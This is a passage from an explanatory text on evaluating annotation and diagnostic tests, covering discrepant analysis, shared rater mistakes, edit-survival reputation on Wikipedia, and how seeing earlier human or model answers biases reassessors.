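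A rater may remember their earlier answer and want to defend it, especially if changing it would mean admitting a mistake. Hiding the earlier label helps only if the rater has forgotten it. Using a new reassessor is more dependable because they have no earlier answer of their own to defend.

Waiting longer or using a new rater won't expose a misconception if the new rater learned the task from the same flawed handbook. The reassessment has to be prone to different errors from the original judgement. For a scan, this might mean doing a biopsy. For a text, it might mean asking someone who knows the author's dialect or period. Researchers can also mix in items with known answers that test for the suspected misconception, and see whether raters keep getting them wrong.

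A judgement can persist because the rater never reconsidered it. As the previous section described, exam candidates leave many answers unchanged because they never return to the question. A tired annotator can likewise click through a list of old labels without rereading the documents. To detect this, a researcher could alter a few documents so that the opposite label is now correct. An annotator who confirms the old label on these has not read them properly.

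These remedies work on different problems, so a study needs several of them before it can treat a repeat as good evidence.

### Would lasting agreement be enough?

Charles Sanders Peirce, a founder of pragmatism, defined the truth in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His main example was the speed of light. One person might calculate it from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by the experimental methods of the physicists Fizeau or Foucault. Their results might differ at first, but would move closer together as each person improved their method.

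Peirce did not think that lasting a long time makes a belief true. He accepted that human stubbornness could keep an arbitrary claim universally accepted for as long as the human race exists, but held that proper investigation would still reach a different one. He also contrasted investigation with clinging to what one already thinks and with accepting what an authority teaches. A rater who repeats a remembered label is clinging to an earlier belief, and two annotators who follow the same mistaken handbook are accepting an authority. Neither the rater's agreement with the earlier label nor the annotators' agreement with each other is the kind Peirce had in mind.

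One objection is that some evidence disappears. If a patient's scan was ambiguous and nobody followed the patient up, there may be nothing left to investigate. Peirce replied that we can't know what future investigation could settle, since people had only recently learned how to find out what stars are made of. This is a reason not to call a question unanswerable, but it does little to help someone choose a label today. On Peirce's definition, only the final opinion has to be true, and nobody can tell from the agreement so far whether the current opinion is final.

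The philosopher Karl Popper argued that surviving a test counts in a theory's favour only if the test was severe, meaning that the theory would probably have failed it if it were false. A reassessment is a severe test of a rating if a wrong rating is unlikely to survive it, so *r* should be low. Asking the rater with the stable misconception again is a weak test, because they repeat 79 percent of their wrong answers. An independent reassessor who is right 90 percent of the time would repeat only 10 percent of those wrong answers, so their reassessment is a much more severe test.

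Popper would have rejected the next step, which is to calculate how likely the rating now is to be right. He held that surviving severe tests shows how a theory has performed so far but doesn't make it probably true. One of his reasons was that a universal law covers infinitely many cases, so he argued that its probability is zero however many tests it passes. That argument doesn't apply to a single label on a single document. If a rater is right on 80 percent of similar documents, the calculation can reasonably start from that figure.

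Mathematicians and philosophers have also studied methods that are certain to reach the truth but never show when they have reached it. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Hilary Putnam (1965) considered a machine that answers a question with yes or no and may change its answer any finite number of times. Its last answer has to be right, but it doesn't have to indicate that the answer is its last.

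For example, suppose the question is whether a certain computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can always answer this correctly and then finish. But a procedure that can revise its answer, and never has to finish, can start with "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right. A switch to "yes" settles the question, but however long the answer has stayed "no", the program might still stop at the next step, so persistence alone never proves that "no" is right.

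E. Mark Gold applied a similar idea to language learning in the 1960s. In Gold's setting, a learner receives information about an unknown language piece by piece and guesses after each piece which language it is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is the same and correct. Suppose the language contains a finite number of sentences, and each one eventually appears. The learner can guess each time that the language consists of exactly the sentences seen so far. This guess is right from the moment the last new sentence appears, but the learner can never be sure that no more new sentences will come.

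So even a rater who was certain to reach the right answer eventually could repeat a wrong one for a very long time. Most raters have no such guarantee. Gold's learner keeps receiving new information, whereas someone who judges the same document ten times sees the same words each time. To say how strongly ten repeats suggest that an answer is right, we would need to know how often this rater repeats wrong answers, which is the kind of estimate the previous section described.

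### Text that survives many editors

Wikipedia comes closer to Peirce's community of investigators, because anyone can change or remove what someone else has written. In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, Adler and de Alfaro (2007) estimated the quality of people's contributions from the survival of their edits. They counted each later editor who left a passage in place as a vote for it.

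When someone adds text, their reputation rises with each of the next ten revisions by other people, as long as some of the text is still there. Apart from a constant, the increase is:

share of the added words that remain × (number of words added)^0.6 × log(1 + reputation of the later editor)

Because of the last term, a vote from an editor with the highest possible reputation counts about 100 times as much as a newcomer's.

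A second rule covers changes such as deletions and reordered paragraphs, and looks at the next three revisions. It is based on whether the edit moved the article towards or away from a later version:

survival = (distance from the old version to the later one − distance from the edited version to the later one) / size of the edit

Distance here means roughly the number of words that must change to turn one version into the other. If the next editor restores the old version, the first distance is zero and the second equals the size of the edit, so survival is −1. If the next editor keeps the whole edit and changes nothing else, survival is +1. Authors usually keep some credit when someone improves their work, but lose reputation when someone reverses it. Editors who remove good work also lose reputation if a third person restores that work.

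Adler and de Alfaro applied the system to the Italian and French Wikipedias, which together had about 5.6 million revisions. On the French Wikipedia, other editors quickly undid 5.7 percent of all edits by registered authors, but 23.9 percent of those by authors with low reputations. So people whose past edits did not last are more likely to have future edits undone, but this doesn't show that those edits were bad, because the reputations and the outcomes both depend on what other editors chose to keep.

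To test quality separately, the researchers asked seven volunteers to rate 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. The table shows how they rated the contributions that did not last.

| | Rated bad | Rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived edits by low-reputation authors | 66% | 19% |
| Short-lived edits by other authors | 16% | 68% |
| Short-lived text by low-reputation authors | 74% | 13% |
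| Short-lived text by other authors | 14% | 85% |

Most of the short-lived contributions by established authors were therefore good. Editors may remove good text because, for example, a news story has developed, the text now belongs in another article, or it was a notice asking for repairs that someone has since made. As with exam answers, how much we can infer about quality from a removal depends on how good the author's work usually is. The volunteers often disagreed with each other, so the percentages are approximate.

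The researchers did not publish matching figures for contributions that lasted, so we can't tell from the study how often surviving text was good. Surviving a single revision is probably weak evidence that text is good, because on the Italian Wikipedia the next revision removed only 3.9 percent of newly added text. By the limit given earlier, if 80 percent of new text were good, at most 83 percent of the text that survived one revision could be good.

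Surviving many revisions could be much stronger evidence, but only if later editors check the text. Someone who corrects a date in the first paragraph of an article may never read the last paragraph, yet the system counts them as having voted for it. Similarly, a gene-variant classification may stay unrevised for years because nobody has reviewed it.

Suppose that 80 percent of new sentences are true and that editors never remove a true one. Each later editor has a 10 percent chance of checking a given sentence, and an editor who checks a false sentence removes it half the time. A false sentence then has a 95 percent chance of surviving each editor and about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten. A sentence that has survived all ten is about 87 percent likely to be true. That figure would be over 99.9 percent if all ten had checked the sentence independently, but still 80 percent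 if all ten had checked it and shared any false belief its author held.

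## What goes wrong when only the disagreements are checked again?

Judging only the disputed items again makes sense when the budget is limited, but using the results to calculate each rater's accuracy causes problems. The calculation counts every answer the raters share as correct, although both raters can be wrong. This mistake has a long history in medical testing, where the procedure is called *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*.

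### Retesting only the conflicting samples

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a new test detects an infection, but has only an older, imperfect test to compare it with. Discrepant analysis has three steps:

1. Run both tests on every sample.
2. Where the results conflict, run a third test, called the resolver. If it contradicts the old test, change the old test's result.
3. Score the new test against the old test's results, including the changes.

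The FDA guidance works through an invented example with 220 people, in which the resolver is always right.

| New test | Old test | People | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The laboratory learns the truth only for the nine people in the middle two rows. The new test was right about eight of them and the old test about one, so the laboratory changes the old test's results for those eight. The two columns of results now agree for 219 people (99.5 percent), up from 211 (95.9 percent).

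| | Before retesting | After retesting | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the new test | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity of the new test | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Retesting brought the specificity closer to the truth but pushed the sensitivity further away, even with a perfect resolver, because both tests missed the condition in six people. When the old test misses someone, the laboratory retests that person only if the new test caught the condition. The retest then confirms the new test's result, but the laboratory counts anyone both tests missed as healthy.

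### Tossing a coin would also raise the score

The scores can rise even if the resolver is no better than chance. The FDA points out that tossing a coin would also improve the apparent agreement. Suppose the tests conflict on 40 of 1,000 samples, 20 in each direction, and the laboratory tosses a coin for each one, with heads meaning infected and tails meaning not infected. On average, half of the tosses will contradict the old test, so the laboratory will change 20 of the old test's results to match the new test's.

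| | Before the tosses | After the tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 80 | 90 |
| Only the new test positive | 20 | 10 |
| Only the old test positive | 20 | 10 |
| Both negative | 880 | 890 |
| Apparent sensitivity of the new test | 80% | 90% |
| Apparent specificity of the new test | 97.8% | 98.9% |

The coin has halved the new test's apparent error rates without providing any information about who is infected.

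The procedure can't lower these figures. If a toss matches the old test, nothing changes. If it matches the new test, a conflict becomes an agreement. No toss can turn an agreement into a conflict, because the laboratory never retests the samples on which the tests agree. In symbols, let *a* be the number of samples on which both tests are positive and *c* the number on which only the old test is. If *x* conflicts become shared positives and *y* become shared negatives, the apparent sensitivity goes from

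a / (a + c) to (a + x) / (a + x + c − y)

Changes of the first kind add successes and changes of the second kind remove failures, so the fraction cannot fall. The same argument applies to specificity. In the FDA's example, even a resolver that was wrong every time would raise agreement from 95.9 to 96.4 percent.

### The same mistake with a human and a model

Suppose a human and a model rate 1,000 yes-or-no items and agree on 900 of them. They are both wrong on 45 of those 900, but nobody knows this. A reassessor judges the remaining 100 items and finds that the human was right on 50 and the model was right on the other 50.

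Each rater's true accuracy is (855 + 50) / 1,000, or 90.5 percent. If we assume that all the shared answers are right, we get (900 + 50) / 1,000, or 95 percent. Each rater made 95 mistakes, and the reassessment could reveal only 50 of them.

When the reassessor judges every disputed item correctly, the overstatement equals the share of all items that both raters got wrong, which is 4.5 percentage points here. It would be much smaller if their mistakes were independent. Two equally accurate raters who made independent mistakes and disagreed on 100 of 1,000 items would both be wrong on only about three items. Each would appear to be 95 percent accurate, but the true figure would be 94.7 percent. However, raters who learned from similar material often make the same mistakes.

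Shared mistakes can also end up in a dataset as correct answers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a system for copying entries from French medical directories published between 1887 and 1906. Two models read each page, the system accepts whatever they agree on, and a person settles the rest. A second pair of models and another person do the same, and a final reviewer looks only at the differences between the two teams' results.

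On a test page with about 380 fields, two mistakes survived the checks. One was in a name that the printer had split with a hyphen, which the answer key gives as "Taibout". Both models in the first pair read "Taitbout", so no person in that team checked it. The models in the second pair read "Taitbout" and "Taihout", and the person chose "Taitbout". The two teams then agreed, so the final reviewer had no reason to check the name. Scoring later models against this result would reward the same mistake and penalize the correct reading.

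### The disputed items can still show who is better

Although the accuracy figures are wrong, the comparison between the raters can be right. When the human and the model agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds the same amount to each score. If the human is right on *h* disputed items and the model on *m*, then across *N* items:

human's accuracy − model's accuracy = (h − m) / N

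Suppose the human was right on 65 of the 100 disputed items and the model on the other 35. The human is then three percentage points more accurate, however many mistakes they share.

| Items on which both are wrong | Human's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Human's mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 93.5% | 35 | 65 |
| 45 | 92.0% | 89.0% | 80 | 110 |
| 300 | 66.5% | 63.5% | 335 | 365 |

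The relative difference does depend on the shared mistakes. The model makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the human in the first row, but only 9 percent more in the last. The formula also works with more than two possible labels, as long as the reassessor can reject both raters' answers.

This helps explain the FDA guidance's warning that retesting only the conflicts, using a reference standard, can show which test is right more often but not by how much. In the FDA's example, the new test is right for 212 people and the old test for 205. The difference of seven comes entirely from the nine conflicts, in which the new test is right eight times and the old test once. Overall, the old test makes about twice as many mistakes as the new one (15 compared with eight), but the laboratory can't tell that from the conflicts, where it makes eight times as many. The laboratory also can't assume that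 the difference would be the same elsewhere. In another version of the example, where the condition is rarer but each test is just as good at recognising people with and without it, the gap in accuracy falls from 3.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

With so few conflicts, an uneven split could also be luck. The usual check is McNemar's test, which asks how often two equally good raters would produce a split at least this uneven. MedCalc's *McNemar test* recommends an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 conflicts. For a split of eight to one, the probability is:

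2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.04

Clinical researchers can use the same logic to save money. *Comparing diagnostic tests* (Hooper, Díaz‐Ordaz and colleagues, 2012) describes a more efficient alternative to the conventional trial, which randomly assigns each patient to one test or the other. In the alternative design, every patient gets both tests, and researchers follow up only those whose results conflict.

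### When the reassessor favours one side

A reassessor who makes mistakes can still rank the raters correctly, provided they are better than chance and equally likely to be wrong whichever side is right. Suppose the human is right on 60 of 100 disputed items and the model on 40, and the reassessor judges 80 percent of each group correctly. The reassessor will side with the human on 56 items, 48 where the human is right and 8 where the model is, and with the model on the other 44. The human still leads, but by 12 items instead of 20.

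Now suppose the reassessor is another model with similar training. It repeats the first model's mistake on 30 of the 60 items where the human was right, and correctly agrees with the first model on 38 of the other 40. In total it agrees with the first model on 68 items and with the human on 32, so the first model looks more accurate even though the human was right more often. Reassessing more items with the same model would only make people more confident in the wrong ranking.

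Something like this may have happened in a comparison of two tests for respiratory viruses. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues, 2026) compared an established test, BioFire, with a new one, RespiV, on 2,000 patient samples. This produced 8,000 pairs of results for the four most important viruses, and 64 of those pairs conflicted. The researchers ran a third test, Xpert, on the conflicting samples. It matched BioFire on 34 and RespiV on 30, a difference that chance could easily explain.

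But the 34 results in BioFire's favour included 14 samples in which only RespiV had detected influenza A. When the researchers sequenced the genetic material that RespiV had copied from these samples, they found influenza A in all 14. They couldn't rule out contamination, but thought the samples most likely contained very small amounts of real virus. Xpert may have missed the virus because the samples had been in a freezer for months. If RespiV was right about all 14, the score would be 44 to 20 in its favour. A resolver that tends to miss weak infections biases the comparison towards tests that also miss them.

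### How serious is the bias?

Researchers had a good reason to try discrepant analysis, because scoring a new test against an imperfect one can make the new test look much worse than it is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical example in which a test that detects 98 percent of cases appears to detect only 67 percent. Raising such a low estimate could make it more accurate.

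Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, responded to claims that the method estimated specificity with less bias than comparison with culture (growing the microbe in a laboratory), and that little bias remained. Using a published example, he argued that the method could substantially overstate both sensitivity and specificity. He also called it "unscientific" because the new test's results help determine who counts as infected, and the standard used to judge a test should not depend on that test.

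Hawkins and colleagues took a middle position. They pointed out that retesting raises the estimates, but that either the original or the revised figure can be closer to the truth. Which is closer depends largely on how many mistakes the two tests share.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 samples are infected. The new test detects 900 of them and gives 180 false alarms, while the old test detects 700 and gives 90 false alarms. Two samples are false alarms on both tests, and a perfect resolver settles every disagreement.

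| Infections that both tests miss | Apparent sensitivity before retesting | Apparent sensitivity after retesting | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, as expected if their misses are unrelated | 80.0% | 92.8% | 90% |
| 90 | 87.6% | 98.9% | 90% |

Retesting reduces the error from ten percentage points to about three in the first row, but increases it from about two points to nine in the second.

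The new test's apparent specificity after retesting is 98.0 percent in both rows, which matches its true value and fits the claim that specificity is barely affected. But if the new test repeated all 90 of the old test's false alarms, its specificity would appear to be 99.0 percent. This error of only one percentage point would make the false alarm rate look half as high as it really is.

The bias is therefore small when the resolver is accurate and the two tests rarely make the same mistake. When the condition is rare, though, a few shared false alarms can make up a large part of the apparent cases and inflate the new test's estimated sensitivity. Hadgu's objection still applies when the bias is small, because the mistakes the tests share are all in the samples that nobody retested, so the retested samples can't show how many there are.

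### Checking some of the agreed items

The solution is to reassess some of the agreed items as well. In the example with the human and the model, a reassessor could judge all 100 disputed items and a random 180 of the 900 agreed ones. Suppose the reassessor finds that both raters were wrong on nine of the 180. Because the sample contains one in five of the agreed items, each mistake found represents five, which gives an estimate of 45 shared mistakes. The estimated accuracy of each rater is then:

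(900 − 45 + 50) / 1,000 = 90.5%

Nine mistakes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the number of shared mistakes runs from about 24 to 83, so each rater's accuracy could be anywhere from about 87 to 93 percent.

Without the weighting, each rater would have 50 + 171 = 221 right answers on the 280 reassessed items, an apparent accuracy of 79 percent. That is far too low, because the reassessed items include all of the disputed items but only a fifth of the agreed ones.

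Hawkins and colleagues showed how to estimate sensitivity and specificity this way, with confidence intervals. In their invented example, a laboratory runs two tests on 3,000 samples, then uses a resolver that is always correct to check 200 samples from each of the four possible combinations of results.

| New test | Old test | Samples | Retested | Positive on retest | Estimated positives in the whole group |
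|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 200 | 30 | 60 |

The new test detected 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 truly positive samples, so its sensitivity is about 95.6 percent. Scoring it against the old test would have given 90 percent, and discrepant analysis 98.6 percent. The method needed 800 retests. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that retesting a simple random sample with the resolver would have needed about 1,450 retests to estimate sensitivity as precisely.

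Finding no mistakes in a small sample is only weak reassurance. Yi had a person check 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models had agreed, one from each column of text, and the person found no errors. If the fields had been a simple random sample, the true error rate could still have been almost 5 percent, which would mean over 500 mistakes in a set of more than 11,000 such fields.

The reassessor also has to be very reliable on the agreed items, because most of those labels are correct. In the human and model example, a reassessor who wrongly overturned 3 percent of the correct labels would report about 26 mistakes that neither rater had made, compared with 45 real ones. A reassessor who shared both raters' misconception would miss the real mistakes.

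For these reasons, the FDA says that the resolver must be a reference standard, and that repeating either of the original tests gives no useful information about performance. The second claim is too pessimistic if the goal is to find individual mistakes, since the exam studies described earlier found that changed answers were often wrong at first. But to estimate accuracy from a rater's own changes, researchers would need to know *q* and *r* and reassess the agreed items too.

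### Reporting agreement instead of accuracy

Researchers without a reference standard can instead report positive and negative percent agreement, described earlier. The FDA says they should also give confidence intervals, the original table of results and a description of the comparison method. If they retest the disagreements, they should report those results separately and leave the original table unchanged. In the human and model example, researchers could report that the two agreed on 900 of 1,000 items, and that a reassessor sided with the human on 50 of the remaining items and with the model on the other 50.

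Overall agreement can be high even when two tests often disagree about who is positive. In another of the FDA's examples, two tests agree on 96.5 percent of 572 people, but the new test is positive for only 40 of the 59 people who test positive on the old one. Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. In the version of the 220-person example with a rarer condition, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9 to 76.8 percent, although neither test is any worse at recognising people with or without the condition.

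### What researchers do in practice

Researchers still differ in how they treat retested disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, follows the FDA's approach by reporting the results of further testing without using them to recalculate performance. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the Idylla IDH1-2 Mutation Assay Kit*, a study of a test for mutations in brain tumours, includes results from a third method in its final analysis when they are available.

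Pryce and colleagues ran a third test only when BioFire and RespiV disagreed. They used the majority result as the standard, and BioFire and RespiV each agreed with it 99.6 percent of the time. But whenever the two gave the same result, they already formed a majority, so the researchers counted both as correct. The standard therefore could not reveal a mistake that BioFire and RespiV shared.

In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026) report agreement before and after retesting. At first, the new test found 222 of the 260 infections that the comparison tests had found, or 85.4 percent. After they retested only the conflicting results, the figure rose to 95.3 percent, which they cite as support for the test's reliability. Retesting changed the verdict on 28 of the 62 conflicts, always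 in the new test's favour, which was the only kind of change the method allowed.

In 27 of those 28 cases, the researchers reclassified an apparent miss by the new test as a correct negative. But in five of the 27, both the original comparison test and another test had been positive. One of these other tests was an antigen test for cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection. The researchers themselves describe antigen testing as more sensitive for this infection than PCR, the DNA-copying method that both the new test and the resolver used.

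## Does it matter what the reassessor has seen?

It matters a great deal, because people tend to move towards an answer they can see. A reassessor who sees the human's first rating or the model's answer will agree with it more often, whether or not it is right. Blind reassessment, in which the reassessor doesn't see the earlier ratings or know who gave them, avoids this bias. But a blind reassessor may miss something that one of the first raters noticed.

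The table compares four common arrangements when the human's first rating is in question. As before, *q* is the chance of keeping a right first rating and *r* the chance of repeating a wrong one.

| What the reassessor does | Effect on *q* and *r* | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the item afresh, seeing no answers | *r* is low unless the reassessor shares the human's mistakes, and *q* depends on the reassessor's skill | Neither, if the reassessor's mistakes are unrelated to both raters' |
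| Reviews their own earlier answer | Raises both | The human |
| Reviews another person's answer | Raises both, usually by less | The human |
| Reviews the model's answer and its reasons | Lowers both | The model |

### How far a visible answer can shift the verdict

Suppose a human and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no items, and each is right on 50 of them. A reassessor who sees neither answer judges 80 percent of the items correctly. When an answer is visible, the reassessor accepts it without checking half the time and judges the item independently the other half.

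| Answer the reassessor sees | *q* | *r* | Sides with the human | Sides with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50 | 50 |
| The human's | 0.90 | 0.60 | 75 | 25 |
| The model's | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25 | 75 |

The raters are equally good, but either one can appear to win by three to one.

Some of these verdicts are still as informative as blind ones. If the reassessor sees the human's answer and rejects it, the likelihood ratio in favour of a human error is (1 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.90) = 4, the same as for a blind reassessor. If the reassessor upholds the human's answer, the ratio in its favour is only 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, because many of those verdicts are copies. When the reassessor sees the model's answer instead, siding with the human is the more informative verdict. These results hold as long as the reassessor copies right and wrong answers equally often.

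The one-sided rule, which counts only revisions as errors, therefore works best when the reassessor sees the human's answer but not the model's. If the reassessor sees only the model's answer, copying inflates the number of revisions, and the rule counts those as errors.

### Seeing another person's answer

Doctors who give second opinions often know what the first doctor concluded. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a randomised trial, tested whether knowing the earlier diagnosis affects their own. Each pathologist examined a set of 18 skin biopsies without seeing any earlier diagnosis. More than a year later, according to Healio (2022), they received the same images with a diagnosis from another experienced specialist. The trial involved 149 pathologists and 5,322 interpretations.

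Seeing an earlier diagnosis shifted pathologists' own diagnoses towards it, whether it was more or less severe than theirs. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that this happened even to pathologists who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, and that some changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. We therefore can't rely on reassessors to say whether an earlier answer affected them. The researchers recommend hiding the first opinion when the aim is an independent diagnosis.

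Copying can also hide disagreements. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on about 1.1 million women from a trial in which every disagreement went to arbitration. When second readers could see the first reader's decision, they were more likely to recall a woman whom the first reader had recalled. Because the readers agreed, these cases did not go to arbitration. Hiding the first reader's decision slightly reduced recalls without clearly changing the number of cancers found. Of the women recalled, 22.1 percent had cancer when the decision was hidden, compared with 20.6 percent when it was visible.

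A blind second reader can catch the first reader's mistakes but also makes new ones. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers recalled 2,928 of 99,013 women. Blind second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Most of these revisions were wrong because very few of the women the first reader had cleared had cancer. Practice varies, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that European guidelines make no recommendation about blinding.

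### Re-editing translation errors

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) compared three of the arrangements directly. Professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of news articles, giving each error a category and a severity. They then edited existing marks, either their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's. They could delete or change any mark and add new ones. Nobody told them where the marks came from, although they may have recognised their own.

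The table shows what happened for every 100 existing marks.

| | Own marks | Colleague's marks | Automatic marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese to English** | | | |
| Kept | 81 | 62 | 48 |
| Changed | 8 | 13 | 23 |
| Deleted | 11 | 25 | 29 |
| Added | 30 | 59 | 174 |
| **English to German** | | | |
| Kept | 83 | 67 | 48 |
| Changed | 6 | 12 | 28 |
| Deleted | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| Added | 41 | 55 | 202 |

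Translators kept their own marks most often, their colleagues' marks less often, and the automatic systems' marks least often. These figures aren't estimates of *q* or *r*, because the existing marks included both real and false errors.

To measure *r* more directly, the researchers planted false errors in one document for each language pair. They picked one or two words that no translator had marked and labelled them as major errors. Translators left 13 percent of these marks unchanged in the Chinese-to-English document and 25 percent in the English-to-German one. One translator kept 79 percent, but the median was 9 percent for Chinese-to-English and 14 percent for English-to-German. Translators would probably keep a colleague's mistaken marks more often, because those usually have some reason behind them, whereas the researchers chose these words at random.

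Missed errors were a bigger problem than wrongly marked ones. Even when translators reviewed their own work, they added about three or four marks for every one they deleted. When a rater leaves a word unmarked, they are judging that it contains no error, but a reviewer who checks only existing marks will never reconsider that judgement.

Checking only the marks raters made would favour whichever rater marks least, because it ignores the errors they missed. The automatic systems look fairly good by this measure, since translators kept or changed more than 70 percent of their marks and deleted the rest. But translators also added many errors that the systems had missed, and in the first round human translators had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems.

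*Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2022) used a design with this limitation. Online workers checked links between names in a text and the matching Wikipedia pages. They could accept, correct or remove a link but not add one. Workers often accepted a higher share of two models' links than of the links in the original human datasets. This suggests that the models' links were at least as acceptable as the human ones, but not that the models had found all the names. Pooling the accepted links from every source showed that the original human labels had missed between 10 and 70 percent of the accepted names, depending on the dataset, but the pool would still lack any name that every source had missed.

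Riley and colleagues had no verified list of translation errors, so they tested whether re-editing made two separate groups of translators agree more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the groups' marks rose from about 0.31 to 0.37 for Chinese to English and from about 0.34 to 0.39 for English to German. Because the groups shared no members, copying within a group can't explain the rise. But the rise doesn't prove that the marks became more accurate, since both groups could have added the same mistaken marks, and marking more words makes chance overlap more likely.

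### Seeing a model's label

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the sources cited in AI-written answers supported the sentences that cited them. Human judges and the language model GPT-4o labeled the support as full, partial or none. On 22 topics, the human judges worked from scratch and matched GPT-4o on 56 percent of 6,742 items. On another 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, and matched it on 72 percent of 4,165 items.

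The 16-point difference may partly reflect easier topics, since the two conditions used different topics. But the pattern suggests judges often accepted GPT-4o's label in borderline cases. Items that GPT-4o labeled partly supported and the human labeled unsupported fell from 15.1 percent of the total when judges worked from scratch to 8.5 percent when they edited GPT-4o's labels. Items that GPT-4o labeled fully supported and the human labeled unsupported did not fall (5.9 percent from scratch and 6.3 percent when editing), so judges still rejected labels that looked plainly wrong to them.

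An experiment that used the same texts in every condition found a larger effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination. Each excerpt went to five workers in each condition, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. The workers' tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent without suggestions, and by 81 to 87 percent when workers saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, depending on how the suggestions appeared on screen. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

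GPT-4's measured performance rose as a result, even though its answers hadn't changed. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong tags, was 0.47 against the unassisted tags and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Some of the suggestions may have corrected real oversights, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. But the suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The tag for people who based their vaccine decisions on data applied to four excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

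Neither study gave people the model's reasons, so a label alone is enough to sway them toward the model's judgment. Thakur and colleagues also had an independent person judge 537 of the disputed items from scratch. On topics where the first judges had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51 percent of the disputes and with the first judge on 31 percent. The independent person also agreed with GPT-4o more often on topics where the first judges had seen its label and rejected it, by 52 percent to 37 percent. The researchers found that human judges sometimes missed supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, which a second look at the label alone would not necessarily reveal.

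### Do the model's reasons inform or persuade?

Reasons can point to this kind of oversight. If a model quotes the sentence that the human missed, the human can check it in seconds. But a model can also argue fluently for a wrong answer.

In the earlier example with 100 disputed items, a blind reassessor would wrongly reject the model's answer on 10 of the 50 items where the model was right, and correctly reject it on 40 of the 50 where it was wrong. Showing the reasons could fix the 10 mistakes, but a persuasive argument could also reverse any of the 40 correct verdicts. The reasons therefore improve the overall result only if they are more than four times as likely to overturn a rejection when the model is right as when it is wrong.

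Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, let a reviewer see language models' reasons and overturn the human answer. They used summaries of 1,020 clinical trials in rheumatology. Two people independently recorded whether each trial tested a drug and how many patients it had randomised, and a third person settled their disagreements. This produced the human "gold standard". Eight small language models answered the same questions. Where at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the gold standard, a fourth person read their justifications and decided whether to change the human answer. The researchers called the result the "platinum standard".

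| | Disputed answers | Changed to the models' answer | Human answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial test a drug? | 88 | 38 (43%) | 50 |
| How many patients did it randomise? | 45 | 18 (40%) | 27 |

The fourth reviewer rejected the models' answer more often than not, and so was not simply deferring to them. The changes to patient numbers are also fairly convincing, because a reviewer can check the arithmetic. Some summaries gave only the size of each treatment group, and individual human reviewers were 23 percentage points less accurate when they had to add these up. A justification that listed the groups and their total would let the fourth reviewer confirm the answer without trusting the model.

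The drug classifications are harder to interpret. Of the 38 changes, 37 went from "drug" to "not a drug". The first reviewers may have repeatedly misapplied the definition, or the models may all have read it more narrowly and led the fourth reviewer to do the same. The first two reviewers had also disagreed with each other on most of the disputed cases, which suggests that the cases were difficult or the definition was unclear. A blind fourth reviewer would have helped to separate these explanations.

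The platinum standard also has the flaw of discrepant analysis. Revisions could only bring it closer to the models' answers, and mistakes that the humans and models shared remained. The researchers then used this standard to score both the models and the original human answers.

### Locking in a blind answer first

Researchers can get the benefits of both designs by collecting two judgements. The reassessor first gives a blind answer that they can't later change, then gives a second one after seeing the model's answer and reasons.

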